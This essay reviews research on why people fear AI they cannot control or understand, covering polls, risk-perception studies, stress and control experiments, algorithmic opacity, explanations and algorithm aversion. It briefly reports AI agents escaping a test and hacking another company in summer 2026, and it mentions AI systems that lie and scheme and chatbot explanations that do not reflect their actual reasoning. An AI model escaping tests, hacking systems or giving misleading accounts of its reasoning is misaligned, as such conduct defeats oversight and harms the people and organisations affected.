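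Answers to the other two questions did change. The share who think AI has a negative impact rose from 36% to 39%, but in a poll of 1,277 people a rise that small could easily be chance. Opposition to using AI to choose military targets grew by eight points, the largest increase in the table. However, that question is about a particular decision, and much else happened in those 14 months besides the agent incidents.

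Polls on the speed of AI development don't show a jump either. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and AP-NORC at 64% in October. The three pollsters used different samples and answer options, so the differences between their figures mean little, but most Americans held this view before the summer.

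Some evidence points the other way. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Perhaps people who were already worried became more so, which a question offering only "more harm" or "more good" would not detect. Young adults' concern is also rising, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), although about half of all adults remain more concerned than excited.

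Opinion may have stayed steady because many people already believed that AI could get out of control, and so learned nothing new from the incidents. In Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), published more than three years before the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% already thought that AI could threaten civilisation. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since 69% in the September poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

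### Does human-like language make people fear losing control?

News stories often describe AI agents in human terms, such as saying that an agent "ran amok". Critics argue that such language gives people a false idea of what AI can do. If the critics are right, some of the fear of losing control may come from the way people write about AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest things to buy or watch). The researchers wrote two versions of each text. One version of the language model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody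 fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants said how much they agreed with statements about losing control. One statement was that humans may no longer be able to turn off AI systems once they become sufficiently advanced. The researchers then compared how much answers changed among readers of the human-like text and readers of the plainer one.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two possibilities, here, that the language has an effect and that it has none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect. The data favoured no effect on agreement with the loss-of-control statements, both for the two technologies combined and for recommendation systems alone. The result was inconclusive for language models alone, the kind of AI that worries people most.

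A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they hadn't. But the evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control was inconclusive.

That last result is hard to interpret because participants rated different statements about control before and after reading. If the later statements were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a real increase in worry. The comparison between human-like and plain language avoids this problem because both groups saw the same statements in the same order. The group that read the warnings had no such comparison.

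Hou and colleagues recruited participants through the website Prolific, and they caution that its users don't represent the general population in age or education. Participants also read the texts in a single session, so the results may not reflect fears that develop over months of reading about AI systems that lie, scheme and escape.

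## Why does lack of control cause fear?

Polls can show that people who worry about AI also want more control over it, but not that a lack of control causes the worry. Psychologists can test this more directly by keeping a threat the same and varying how much control people have over it. They did this with loud noise around the early 1970s and later ran similar experiments with robots. The results support a link between control and stress, but other factors explain at least part of people's fear of AI.

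### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying why people fear some hazards far more than one would expect from the death tolls. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power and bicycles, on characteristics including how new and how deadly each one was, and how well people could control it. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises the results.

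They then looked for characteristics that rose and fell together. People tended to dread the hazards they rated as hard to control, and to think them deadly and likely to kill many people at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, combined these ratings into a factor called dread risk. Another factor, unknown risk, combined ratings of how new a hazard was, how poorly people and scientists understood it, and how slowly its harm appeared. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unknown risk was less closely related to these views.

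Uncontrollability is part of the dread factor, but that doesn't prove it causes dread. Nuclear war is uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these frightens people. People may also call a hazard uncontrollable because it already scares them.

Slovic's two factors, dread and the unknown, may also be too simple a summary. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine characteristics. Two dimensions explained almost 80% of the variation in the ratings, but the first explained most of that and had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought each source was. Some ratings of how new or unknown a risk was correlated with the first dimension at least as strongly as with the second, so dread and the unknown may be harder to separate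 than Slovic's work suggested. Hussain and colleagues' only question about control was whether the individual exposed to a risk could control it, which is closer to a loan applicant's control over her own case than to a government's ability to shut down a dangerous AI.

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Slovic's method to digital hazards. They sorted respondents into four groups with different levels of dread and unknown risk. Every group rated AI the least familiar and most uncertain hazard, which puts it at the far end of the unknown factor, at least among digital hazards. This result doesn't show that people dread AI more than hazards such as identity theft, or that they feel less able to control it.

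### Three kinds of personal control

Slovic's method gives each hazard a single score for control, but people can have control over a threat in several ways. In a 1973 review of experiments on stress, the psychologist James Averill distinguished three:

- Behavioural control is the ability to act on the threat itself, for example by stopping it, weakening it or deciding when it comes.
- Cognitive control is the ability to make a threat less stressful by learning about it or seeing it differently.
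- Decisional control is having a choice among courses of action.

When a bank uses AI to judge loan applications, an applicant has behavioural control if she can get a refusal reversed, and decisional control if she can choose between the AI and a loan officer. If she can only read about how the model works, or remind herself that a refusal doesn't reflect on her character, she has only cognitive control. This doesn't change the bank's decision, but it may make the decision less upsetting.

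In the experiments Averill reviewed, each kind of control sometimes reduced stress, sometimes increased it and sometimes made no difference. He thought the effect depended largely on what the control meant to the person. For instance, choosing between two bad loans could leave someone feeling responsible for a result she would otherwise have blamed on the bank.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

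The psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer ran the best-known experiments on behavioural control around 1970. They played bursts of loud noise to people working on simple tasks. Some participants had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters said they would rather nobody used it. These participants left it alone, so they heard as much noise as the people without a button.

After the noise ended, people who had been given a button to stop it persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading than those without one. Believing they could stop the noise was apparently enough, since a button that is never pressed can't reduce the noise.

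Another psychologist, Suzanne Miller, argued in 1979 that control guarantees a limit on how bad things can get. Someone with a stop button can put up with the noise because she knows she can end it if it becomes unbearable. An off switch for AI could reassure people in the same way even if nobody ever used it, provided they believed it would work.

Glass and Singer's experiment differs from the case of AI in important ways. They measured persistence and accuracy rather than fear, and their participants could hear what was bothering them. The participants could also press the button themselves, whereas a company or a government would control the off switch for a very capable AI. Someone who trusts neither may not find that switch very comforting.

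A sense of control may matter mainly under serious pressure. In *The Role of Perceived Control in the Stress–Anxiety Pathway* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 225 adults (average age 26) to a low-stress or a high-stress condition. Perceived control lessened stress and anxiety only in the high-stress condition. It seemed to reduce anxiety by making people feel less stressed.

The researchers varied the stress but not people's sense of control, which they treated as a personality trait. People who generally feel in control of their lives may also have more money or better health, and either could keep them calm. So unlike the noise experiments, these results can't show that giving people control would protect them. If the pattern carries over to AI, a right of appeal might calm someone who is about to lose her house but do little for someone whose bank has refused her a slightly higher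 card limit.

### Robots that can ignore orders

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested whether people fear machines that humans can't control. They showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks, presenting the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as significantly more threatening, had more negative attitudes towards them and were more opposed to robotics research.

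This is more direct evidence than a poll can give, because the researchers decided what each group would believe about the robots. But they changed both whether the robots could work on their own and whether they could refuse orders. These abilities don't always go together. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, works on its own but still stops when its owner tells it to. A reliable override would remove most of the fear if people minded only the refusal, but it might not help much if they minded the independence.

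Stein, Liebold and Ohler (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, measured people's sense of control more directly. In a laboratory, 125 people met a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing their personality. The less control participants felt they had over the situation, the more threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

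Being assessed by a machine is closer to a loan applicant's position than watching a video of robots is. However, Stein and colleagues found only correlations, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who disliked the character from the start may have felt less in control of the meeting as a result.

### Autonomy, powerlessness and conspiracy beliefs

People who feel powerless are more likely to believe in conspiracy theories, so autonomous AI could make people more suspicious if it makes them feel powerless. *Suspicious of AI?* examined this in four studies with 1,897 people in the United States and China. Participants rated claims, for example that governments and companies use AI to monitor everyone constantly, or that AI itself collects information to control humanity. People who believed one kind of claim usually believed the other, so the researchers combined the ratings into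 a single score.

In a survey of 300 people, those who saw AI as more autonomous believed more in these conspiracies (correlation of 0.32). They were only slightly more likely to say that AI made them feel powerless (0.19) or made important areas of their lives uncontrollable (0.16). Neither feeling was common, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers then tested which feelings could explain the link between AI autonomy and conspiracy beliefs. Powerlessness didn't explain it. A lack of control over one's own life explained only a small part, and the belief that AI threatens society explained more than three times as much. People who are suspicious of autonomous AI seem to worry less about their own helplessness than about what will happen to everyone.

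Three experiments tested whether autonomy causes suspicion. Participants read about a fictional AI that either needed input from its users or could work without it, and that served either the users' interests or the company's. The table shows average agreement with conspiracy claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI works without it | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
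|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 people | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 people | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, 797 people in the US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

In each experiment, people were more suspicious of the more autonomous AI, by about a third to three-fifths of a standard deviation, which is a small to medium effect. Every average was below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant didn't believe there was a conspiracy even when the AI was more autonomous.

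Whose interests the AI served mattered about as much as whether it could act alone, though in the last experiment this effect was much stronger in China than in the United States. This is consistent with the polls in which people fear misuse at least as much as AI escaping human control. A chatbot that acts only on instructions can still steer a customer towards the loan that earns the bank the most.

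It is less clear that people objected to losing control. The researchers described autonomy in ways that raised privacy issues, so participants may have disliked the idea of an app watching them. The experiments also didn't measure powerlessness, so the only evidence about it is the weak correlation in the survey. They did measure perceived threat to society, which explained the effect of autonomy for the shopping apps but not for the banking chatbot. A pooled analysis supports the role of threat overall, but the effects in its published table have the opposite signs from those in the separate studies, possibly because of a coding error.

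### Do people fear machines for being too human?

Autonomous machines may also disturb people because people associate acting independently with being human. On this view, a robot that makes its own choices is unsettling because it makes people seem less special, even if its owner can switch it off at any time.

Ferrari and colleagues argue that human-like robots threaten people's sense of being distinct. They describe research in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of such robots in everyday life. Many feared that the robots would threaten human relations and human identity, and many also feared that someone would use them for evil.

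An experiment by Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues supports the idea that lack of control isn't the only cause of fear. They showed people either an android that closely resembled a human or a humanoid robot that had a human shape but was obviously a machine. When participants were told that the robot could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks, those who saw the android found robots more threatening than those who saw the humanoid did. There was no significant difference when participants were told nothing about the robot's abilities. Looking human doesn't make a robot harder to switch off, so the extra threat from the android must have come from something other than a lack of control.

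But concern about human uniqueness can't easily replace lack of control as the explanation. Złotowski and colleagues separated threats to human identity from "realistic" threats to jobs, resources and safety. Both helped explain why people reacted badly to autonomous robots, and the realistic threats often explained more. In the virtual reality study, people's sense of control and their views about human uniqueness each predicted how threatened they felt. A loan applicant who fears an automated refusal is probably more worried about getting the loan than about human uniqueness.

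### Is it uncertainty that people dislike?

Someone who can't control a threat usually can't predict it either, so dislike of uncertainty could be mistaken for fear of losing control. A stop button also reduces uncertainty, because people who have one know how bad the noise can get. Glass and Singer also compared noise at regular intervals with noise at random intervals. People who had heard the random noise did worse on the tasks afterwards, even though nobody in either group could stop it.

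Lending shows that a person can have more control over a decision but less certainty about its outcome. If a bank publishes a rule that it refuses everyone with a credit score below 600, an applicant with a score of 580 can predict her refusal perfectly but do nothing about it that day. If the bank lets her appeal to an officer whose decisions seem random, she has more control and less certainty. She should prefer the published rule if she mainly dislikes uncertainty, and the appeal if she mainly wants control.

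This explanation probably applies to AI, since respondents in Carbone and colleagues' study found it the most uncertain digital hazard. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the main influences on how risky people think AI is. It also notes that researchers have done little systematic work on how people form these views.

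Daily users of AI in the Rutgers University survey were about as worried as everyone else, although regular use should reduce fear if unfamiliarity caused most of it. These users may know how a chatbot behaves in a conversation but not why a bank's model rejects applicants or what AI will do to their jobs. Experience may also calm some people and alarm others, which an average would hide.

### Could the fear be sound judgement?

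People may fear AI that they can't control simply because it is more dangerous. Hearing that a robot can ignore orders gives people relevant information about its safety, so their worry doesn't require a special psychological mechanism. The importance of realistic threats in the robot experiment fits this view, as do the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

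In research at the University of Zurich, respondents clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from concrete problems, and most worried more about immediate risks of AI than about a theoretical future in which it threatens humanity. Lack of control alone doesn't seem to explain their fear, because people would have the least control in that future. Perhaps they worry less about it because they think it is less likely.

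The noise experiments are harder to explain this way, because everyone heard the same noise whether or not they had a button. A defender of the sound-judgement view could reply that the button was an advantage even though nobody pressed it, just as a fire extinguisher is worth having even if there is never a fire.

That view is harder to reconcile with the finding that people consistently see more useful technologies as safer, which *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports in a review of research on technologies including nuclear energy and genetically modified food. A careful estimate of danger shouldn't fall just because a technology is useful. For AI, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that perceived benefits predicted people's overall view more strongly than perceived risks did, with standardised coefficients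 of 0.71 and −0.50. Someone who relies on AI for her work may therefore judge it safer than it is.

The public and experts can also disagree sharply about risk. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 hazards by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed expected deaths, whereas the public also considered whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe and whether those exposed to it had any choice. Slovic didn't conclude that the public was simply wrong. These concerns are reasonable, and a count of deaths leaves them out.

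Academic AI experts also see less risk in AI than the public does and give risk less weight in their overall judgement of it, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Experts on nuclear power could consult decades of accident records, but there is no such record for humanity losing control of AI, so the AI experts' lower ratings can't show that the public is too afraid of it.

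It is easier to check whether people fear AI because of its errors when the decisions are ordinary ones. A bank, for example, can estimate how often its model and its loan officers turn down people who would have repaid. If the model makes fewer of these mistakes and an applicant who knows this still fears it more than a loan officer, she is reacting to something other than its error rate. She may want someone she can argue with, or a reason she can understand.

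## Why are people uneasy about decisions they cannot understand?

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may never learn why. A system is opaque when people can't see or understand the reasons for its outputs. Opacity probably adds to unease about AI, since poor understanding of a risk is part of Slovic's "unknown risk" factor. But it can't be the only cause, because people are less troubled by judges and doctors, whose reasoning they often understand little better than a computer's.

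### Three sources of opacity

*Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason.

Any of three things could keep a loan applicant from understanding why she was refused. The bank may know that its model marks down people who have recently moved house, but keep this secret so that competitors can't copy the model. Or it may publish the model's code, which the applicant can't read, although a friend who programs could. If the model uses machine learning, even the friend may not be able to explain the decision. The model might combine hundreds of details about the applicant, such as her postcode and the day she gets paid, in a way that doesn't resemble any reason a person would give for refusing a loan.

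*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Burrell separated these sources because they call for different remedies. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that built-in explanations can help both with people's lack of technical knowledge and with the mismatch in reasoning. Secrecy is harder to solve, and it is sometimes better to keep it, since a bank that published its fraud checks would help fraudsters.

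A bank could also choose to withhold information and blame machine learning. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because they can help decision-makers avoid accountability. It argues that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. For example, a bank could reveal what it designed its model to predict and what data it used, without explaining the model's calculations. An applicant who learned that the model predicts the bank's profit, rather than whether she will repay, would know something important about why she was refused.

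### How much developers can explain

Even developers often can't fully explain their models' outputs. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), an expert may be unable to trace an output because the model has too many connections and weights to inspect. Some opacity may remain even with unlimited time to inspect them, because the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that even an expert typically won't know what pattern a machine-learning system identified or how it did so.

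Developers can still find out which inputs matter. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes one method, which is to change the inputs to a trained model and see how the output changes. If adding £5,000 to an applicant's income turns a refusal into an approval, and changing her address does nothing, then income mattered and the address didn't, at least in her case. The method doesn't show why the model gives income that much weight.

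Asking a chatbot for its reasons is less reliable. Large language models can write out their reasoning step by step, but *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites research showing that these explanations may not reflect what produced the answer. A bank that used such a model could send the applicant a sensible, well-written reason that had nothing to do with why she was refused.

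### Human decision-makers are opaque too

In 2013 an American named Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him at high risk of reoffending. He appealed over what Burrell calls secrecy, arguing that because the algorithm was proprietary, he couldn't understand how it had reached this rating.

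*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) points out that judges, like algorithms, assess defendants without explaining how they do it. People seem to mind this less in judges. In three experiments described in the paper's supplement, with about 200 people each, participants rated how fully a decision-maker should have to explain itself, on a scale from 1 to 7. They wanted explanations from humans too, but less strongly. Their demand for transparency averaged 5.79 for an algorithm assessing a defendant and 5.17 for a judge. The gap was wider for hiring (5.66 against 4.73) and narrower for medical scans (5.77 against 5.43).

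Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people expect less explanation from humans because they think they already understand other people. To test this, they borrowed a method from research on everyday knowledge. People often believe they know how a zip works, but they become less confident when asked to explain it because they discover steps they can't fill in.

The researchers ran three experiments with about 400 people each. Every participant read about either a human or an algorithm doing a job, such as assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending. Half rated their understanding of the decision process straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 (no understanding) to 7 (complete understanding).

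| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing a defendant | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter watching video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm analysing video interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

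People rated their understanding of a judge's reasoning lower after trying to explain it, which suggests they had overestimated how well they understood it. Before explaining, they rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points above that of the algorithm, but afterwards the gap was only 0.19. They also overestimated their understanding of algorithms, but by less. After explaining, they still rated their understanding of recruiters 0.80 points above that of algorithms, perhaps because many people have been through job interviews and know something about how recruiters think.

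Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same illusion in medicine. In one experiment, people rated how well they understood how a dermatologist or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, wrote an explanation, and then rated their understanding again. Ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, according to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020). Across five experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario and colleagues found that participants thought they understood human providers better than algorithms, and that this belief made them more reluctant to use an algorithm.

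### Why humans seem easier to understand

People may think they understand a human decision-maker because they imagine how they would make the decision themselves. Bonezzi and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 in the second. The two groups' ratings of their understanding of an algorithm were almost the same (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, people who first listed ways they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of one at 3.25, compared with 4.17 among people who hadn't made a list.

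Similarly, a loan applicant may think about how she would judge an application and assume that the loan officer does the same, although he may be refusing everyone he sees because he is in a bad mood.

This illusion explains only part of people's distrust of algorithms. In another experiment, 300 people imagined that a company had rejected them after a video interview. They trusted the decision more if a recruiter had made it (4.05 out of 7) than if an algorithm had (2.88). Differences in how well people thought they understood the decision-maker accounted statistically for a little over a third of this gap. That share is uncertain, because people who already trust recruiters may be more inclined to say they understand them.

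Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to demand more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate humans. Emma Young, a staff writer at the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, responds that the algorithms' greater accuracy is an important condition, and that clear evidence of it would do more to convince a sceptical public. Bonezzi and colleagues studied only cases in which people had no information about how either the human or the algorithm worked. A judge who has to give written reasons is less opaque than the judge in their experiments.

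People also have a practical reason to mind opacity less in a human. United Nations University's *Rational opacity* argues that people can question and appeal a flawed human judgment, and sometimes get it overturned, while a biased algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day is much harder to contest. If so, people who prefer the equally opaque human aren't necessarily under an illusion. However, this advantage depends as much on the bank's rules as on who decides, because a bank could allow appeals against its model but not against its loan officers.

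### Do explanations reassure people?

A very brief explanation can make people more willing to use AI. Cadario and colleagues found that short descriptions of how an algorithm detects skin cancer, such as a single diagram, increased people's sense of understanding and their willingness to use the algorithm. They then tested Google adverts for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. When the advert mentioned that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, people clicked on it 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% without this detail. A line of advertising can't have taught people much about the algorithm, so feeling that they understood it was apparently enough to make more of them click.

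The effect looks smaller across many studies. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it. They call this moderate, but explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. They define trust as confidence in a system's performance and leave out its emotional side, so the result is weak evidence about whether explanations make people less uneasy.

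Even people who welcome explanations can be only mildly positive about them. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians agreed that explanations increased their trust in a model's predictions, but their average answer was only about halfway between neutral and the next point up the scale. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review which found that clear, relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, but confusing ones could have no effect or lower it.

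Sometimes people care more about who made a system than about understanding it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the calculations, but it did little to change their experience of the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed researchers had made it, not a profit-seeking company. A bank's customer might also find it more reassuring to know whose interests a model serves than how it works.

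The type of explanation may matter too. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £32,000. An interval version gives a range, such as £32,000 to £40,000. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only the interval version significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid key information about the case.

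### When explanations mislead or overwhelm

More trust in an AI helps only if the AI is right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose medicines for patients in 15 written cases. The students received advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and some also saw its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made students 6.3 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right and 4.9 points less accurate when it was wrong.

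Explanations still helped overall, by about 3.3 points, because the AI was usually right. But GPT-4o's explanations were equally persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong, so the students couldn't use them to spot errors. Telling the students how likely the advice was to be correct didn't protect them. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered their scores by 6.6 points if it came with probabilities, and by only 3.1 if it didn't.

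Other research also finds modest benefits from explanations. In an experiment with 4,302 people, explanations helped participants classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*). Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles found that adding explanations to an AI's advice improved people's decisions only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. All of these results concern accuracy, and people can make better decisions without feeling less uneasy about AI.

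People can also have too much information. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who couldn't, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. They also didn't follow its predictions any more closely than the others did. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of 20 papers on explanations, reports that giving people several types of explanation at once could increase mental effort.

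Detailed reasons may even make people feel less in charge. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 university students, mostly in business, a series of workplace decisions with recommendations from an AI. Half saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning with each recommendation, and the others saw only a brief statement. All the students rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome" on a scale from 1 to 5. Perceived autonomy averaged 3.73 among students who saw the detailed reasoning and 3.84 among the others.

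That difference is small, and it was statistically significant in only two of the six scenarios tested. The students' general feelings about working with AI didn't differ between the groups. The researchers suggest that a long list of reasons makes users feel that the AI has already done the thinking and they are only signing off on it. This might apply to a loan officer reading a model's recommendation, but probably not to the applicant, who doesn't make the decision.

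Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel empowered, which gave them an illusion of understanding the algorithm. This illusion could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A bank could therefore make customers feel more in control by adding a link saying "Why was I refused?" to its letters, even if they could do no more about a refusal than before.

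### Understanding a refusal and changing it

Understanding a decision is different from having control over it. Suppose a bank refuses a 67-year-old woman a loan because it doesn't make loans that run past the borrower's 75th birthday. She understands the refusal but can't change her age. Another applicant might appeal and get his loan from an officer, even though neither of them finds out why the model rejected him.

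The woman has at most what Averill called cognitive control, because the explanation may make the refusal easier to bear without changing it. An explanation gives an applicant actual control only if it identifies something she can do. If her refusal letter lists a payment as missed when she made it, she can point out the mistake, but she still needs someone with the power to correct it, and a legal right to an explanation would not by itself provide that person.

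People's preferences suggest that they value explanations partly for what they can do with them. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between explanations of targeted adverts and loan decisions. Counterfactual explanations were generally unpopular, but less so after a negative decision such as a refused loan, when they tell the applicant how she could have got the loan. Ramon and colleagues also suggest another reason, that people generally prefer to think about positive outcomes.

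The easiest explanation to understand isn't always the most useful. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), an announcement by a research group in Italy, describes an experiment in which 288 people used an AI-assisted system for approving loans. The participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other kinds, but made more accurate decisions with them.

People who distrust an AI may want to see the evidence rather than its explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims with an AI's help and could consult both its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI less used the evidence more (trust and evidence use had a correlation of −0.29) and the explanation less. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A suspicious loan applicant might similarly ask to see her credit file instead of the bank's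 summary.

When a worried person says that she doesn't understand how an AI decides, what she wants may depend on whether it has already made a decision about her. If a bank has just refused her, she probably wants mostly control, and asks for a reason because it might help her change the result. If no AI has made a decision about her yet, she has no result to change and may simply want to know how such systems would treat her. These are inferences, because studies of explanations mostly measure trust, reliance or accuracy rather than worry.

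Researchers could test this by letting refused loan applicants choose either a full explanation or an appeal, but not both. Someone who needs the money would surely choose the appeal. But an applicant who suspects the bank turned her down because of her ethnicity might prefer the explanation, even if she has already borrowed the money elsewhere.

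## Do people accept AI decisions more readily when a human can change them?

People who use an algorithm's advice are much more willing to rely on it if they can change it, even slightly. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with computer forecasts. It is less clear whether people subject to a decision, such as loan applicants, accept it more readily because an official could change it.

This research began with the observation that people often choose human forecasters over statistical models, even though the models usually forecast better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In five experiments, participants decided whether to stake their earnings on an algorithm's future forecasts, and some saw it make forecasts first. Those who had seen its forecasts were much more likely to choose a human, even if they had seen the algorithm outperform the human.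 They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. But most participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose to use it, so they can't have strongly disliked algorithms from the start.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

If people avoid algorithms because they can't forgive the errors, they might be more willing to use them when they can correct those errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people in a university laboratory. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of those who took the test. Participants earned up to $5 for accurate estimates.

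The researchers told all participants that analysts had built a statistical model from data on thousands of students, and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then had to choose between the model's estimates and their own for the whole task. The researchers varied what participants could do with the model if they chose it.

| What people could do with the model's estimates | Share who chose the model |
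|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |
| Adjust all 20 by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could adjust the model's estimates made smaller errors on average and earned more, because more of them used the model and not because they were better forecasters. Another group didn't have to choose whether to use the model. They saw all of its estimates, could use them as they liked, and moved them by about 8 percentiles on average.

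In a second experiment with 816 people online, the researchers tightened the limit on how much people could change the model's estimates. When people couldn't change them at all, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2.

### Why the size of the change hardly mattered

An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to correct a model whose errors average 17.5 percentiles. Under the second experiment's rules, it could have raised a participant's bonus by at most 10 cents. Even so, allowing this small adjustment raised the share of participants who chose the model by 21 percentage points.

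Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but didn't particularly want more of it. If people had wanted control mainly to correct the model's mistakes, a limit of 10 percentiles should have attracted more of them than a limit of 2. People also didn't use all the control they had. On average, they moved the estimates by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2.

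The experiment tested only a narrow range of limits, though. The researchers acknowledge that a limit of 1 percentile might have put people off and that a limit of 20 might have attracted more.

People also like to be able to adjust a human's forecasts. In another experiment with 2,014 participants, the option to adjust raised the share who used an algorithm's estimates from 46% to 69%, and the share who used a non-expert earlier participant's estimates from 21% to 41%. Because the two increases were about the same size, people apparently dislike committing to any imperfect judgement they can't adjust, and these results are weak evidence of a special need for control over machines.

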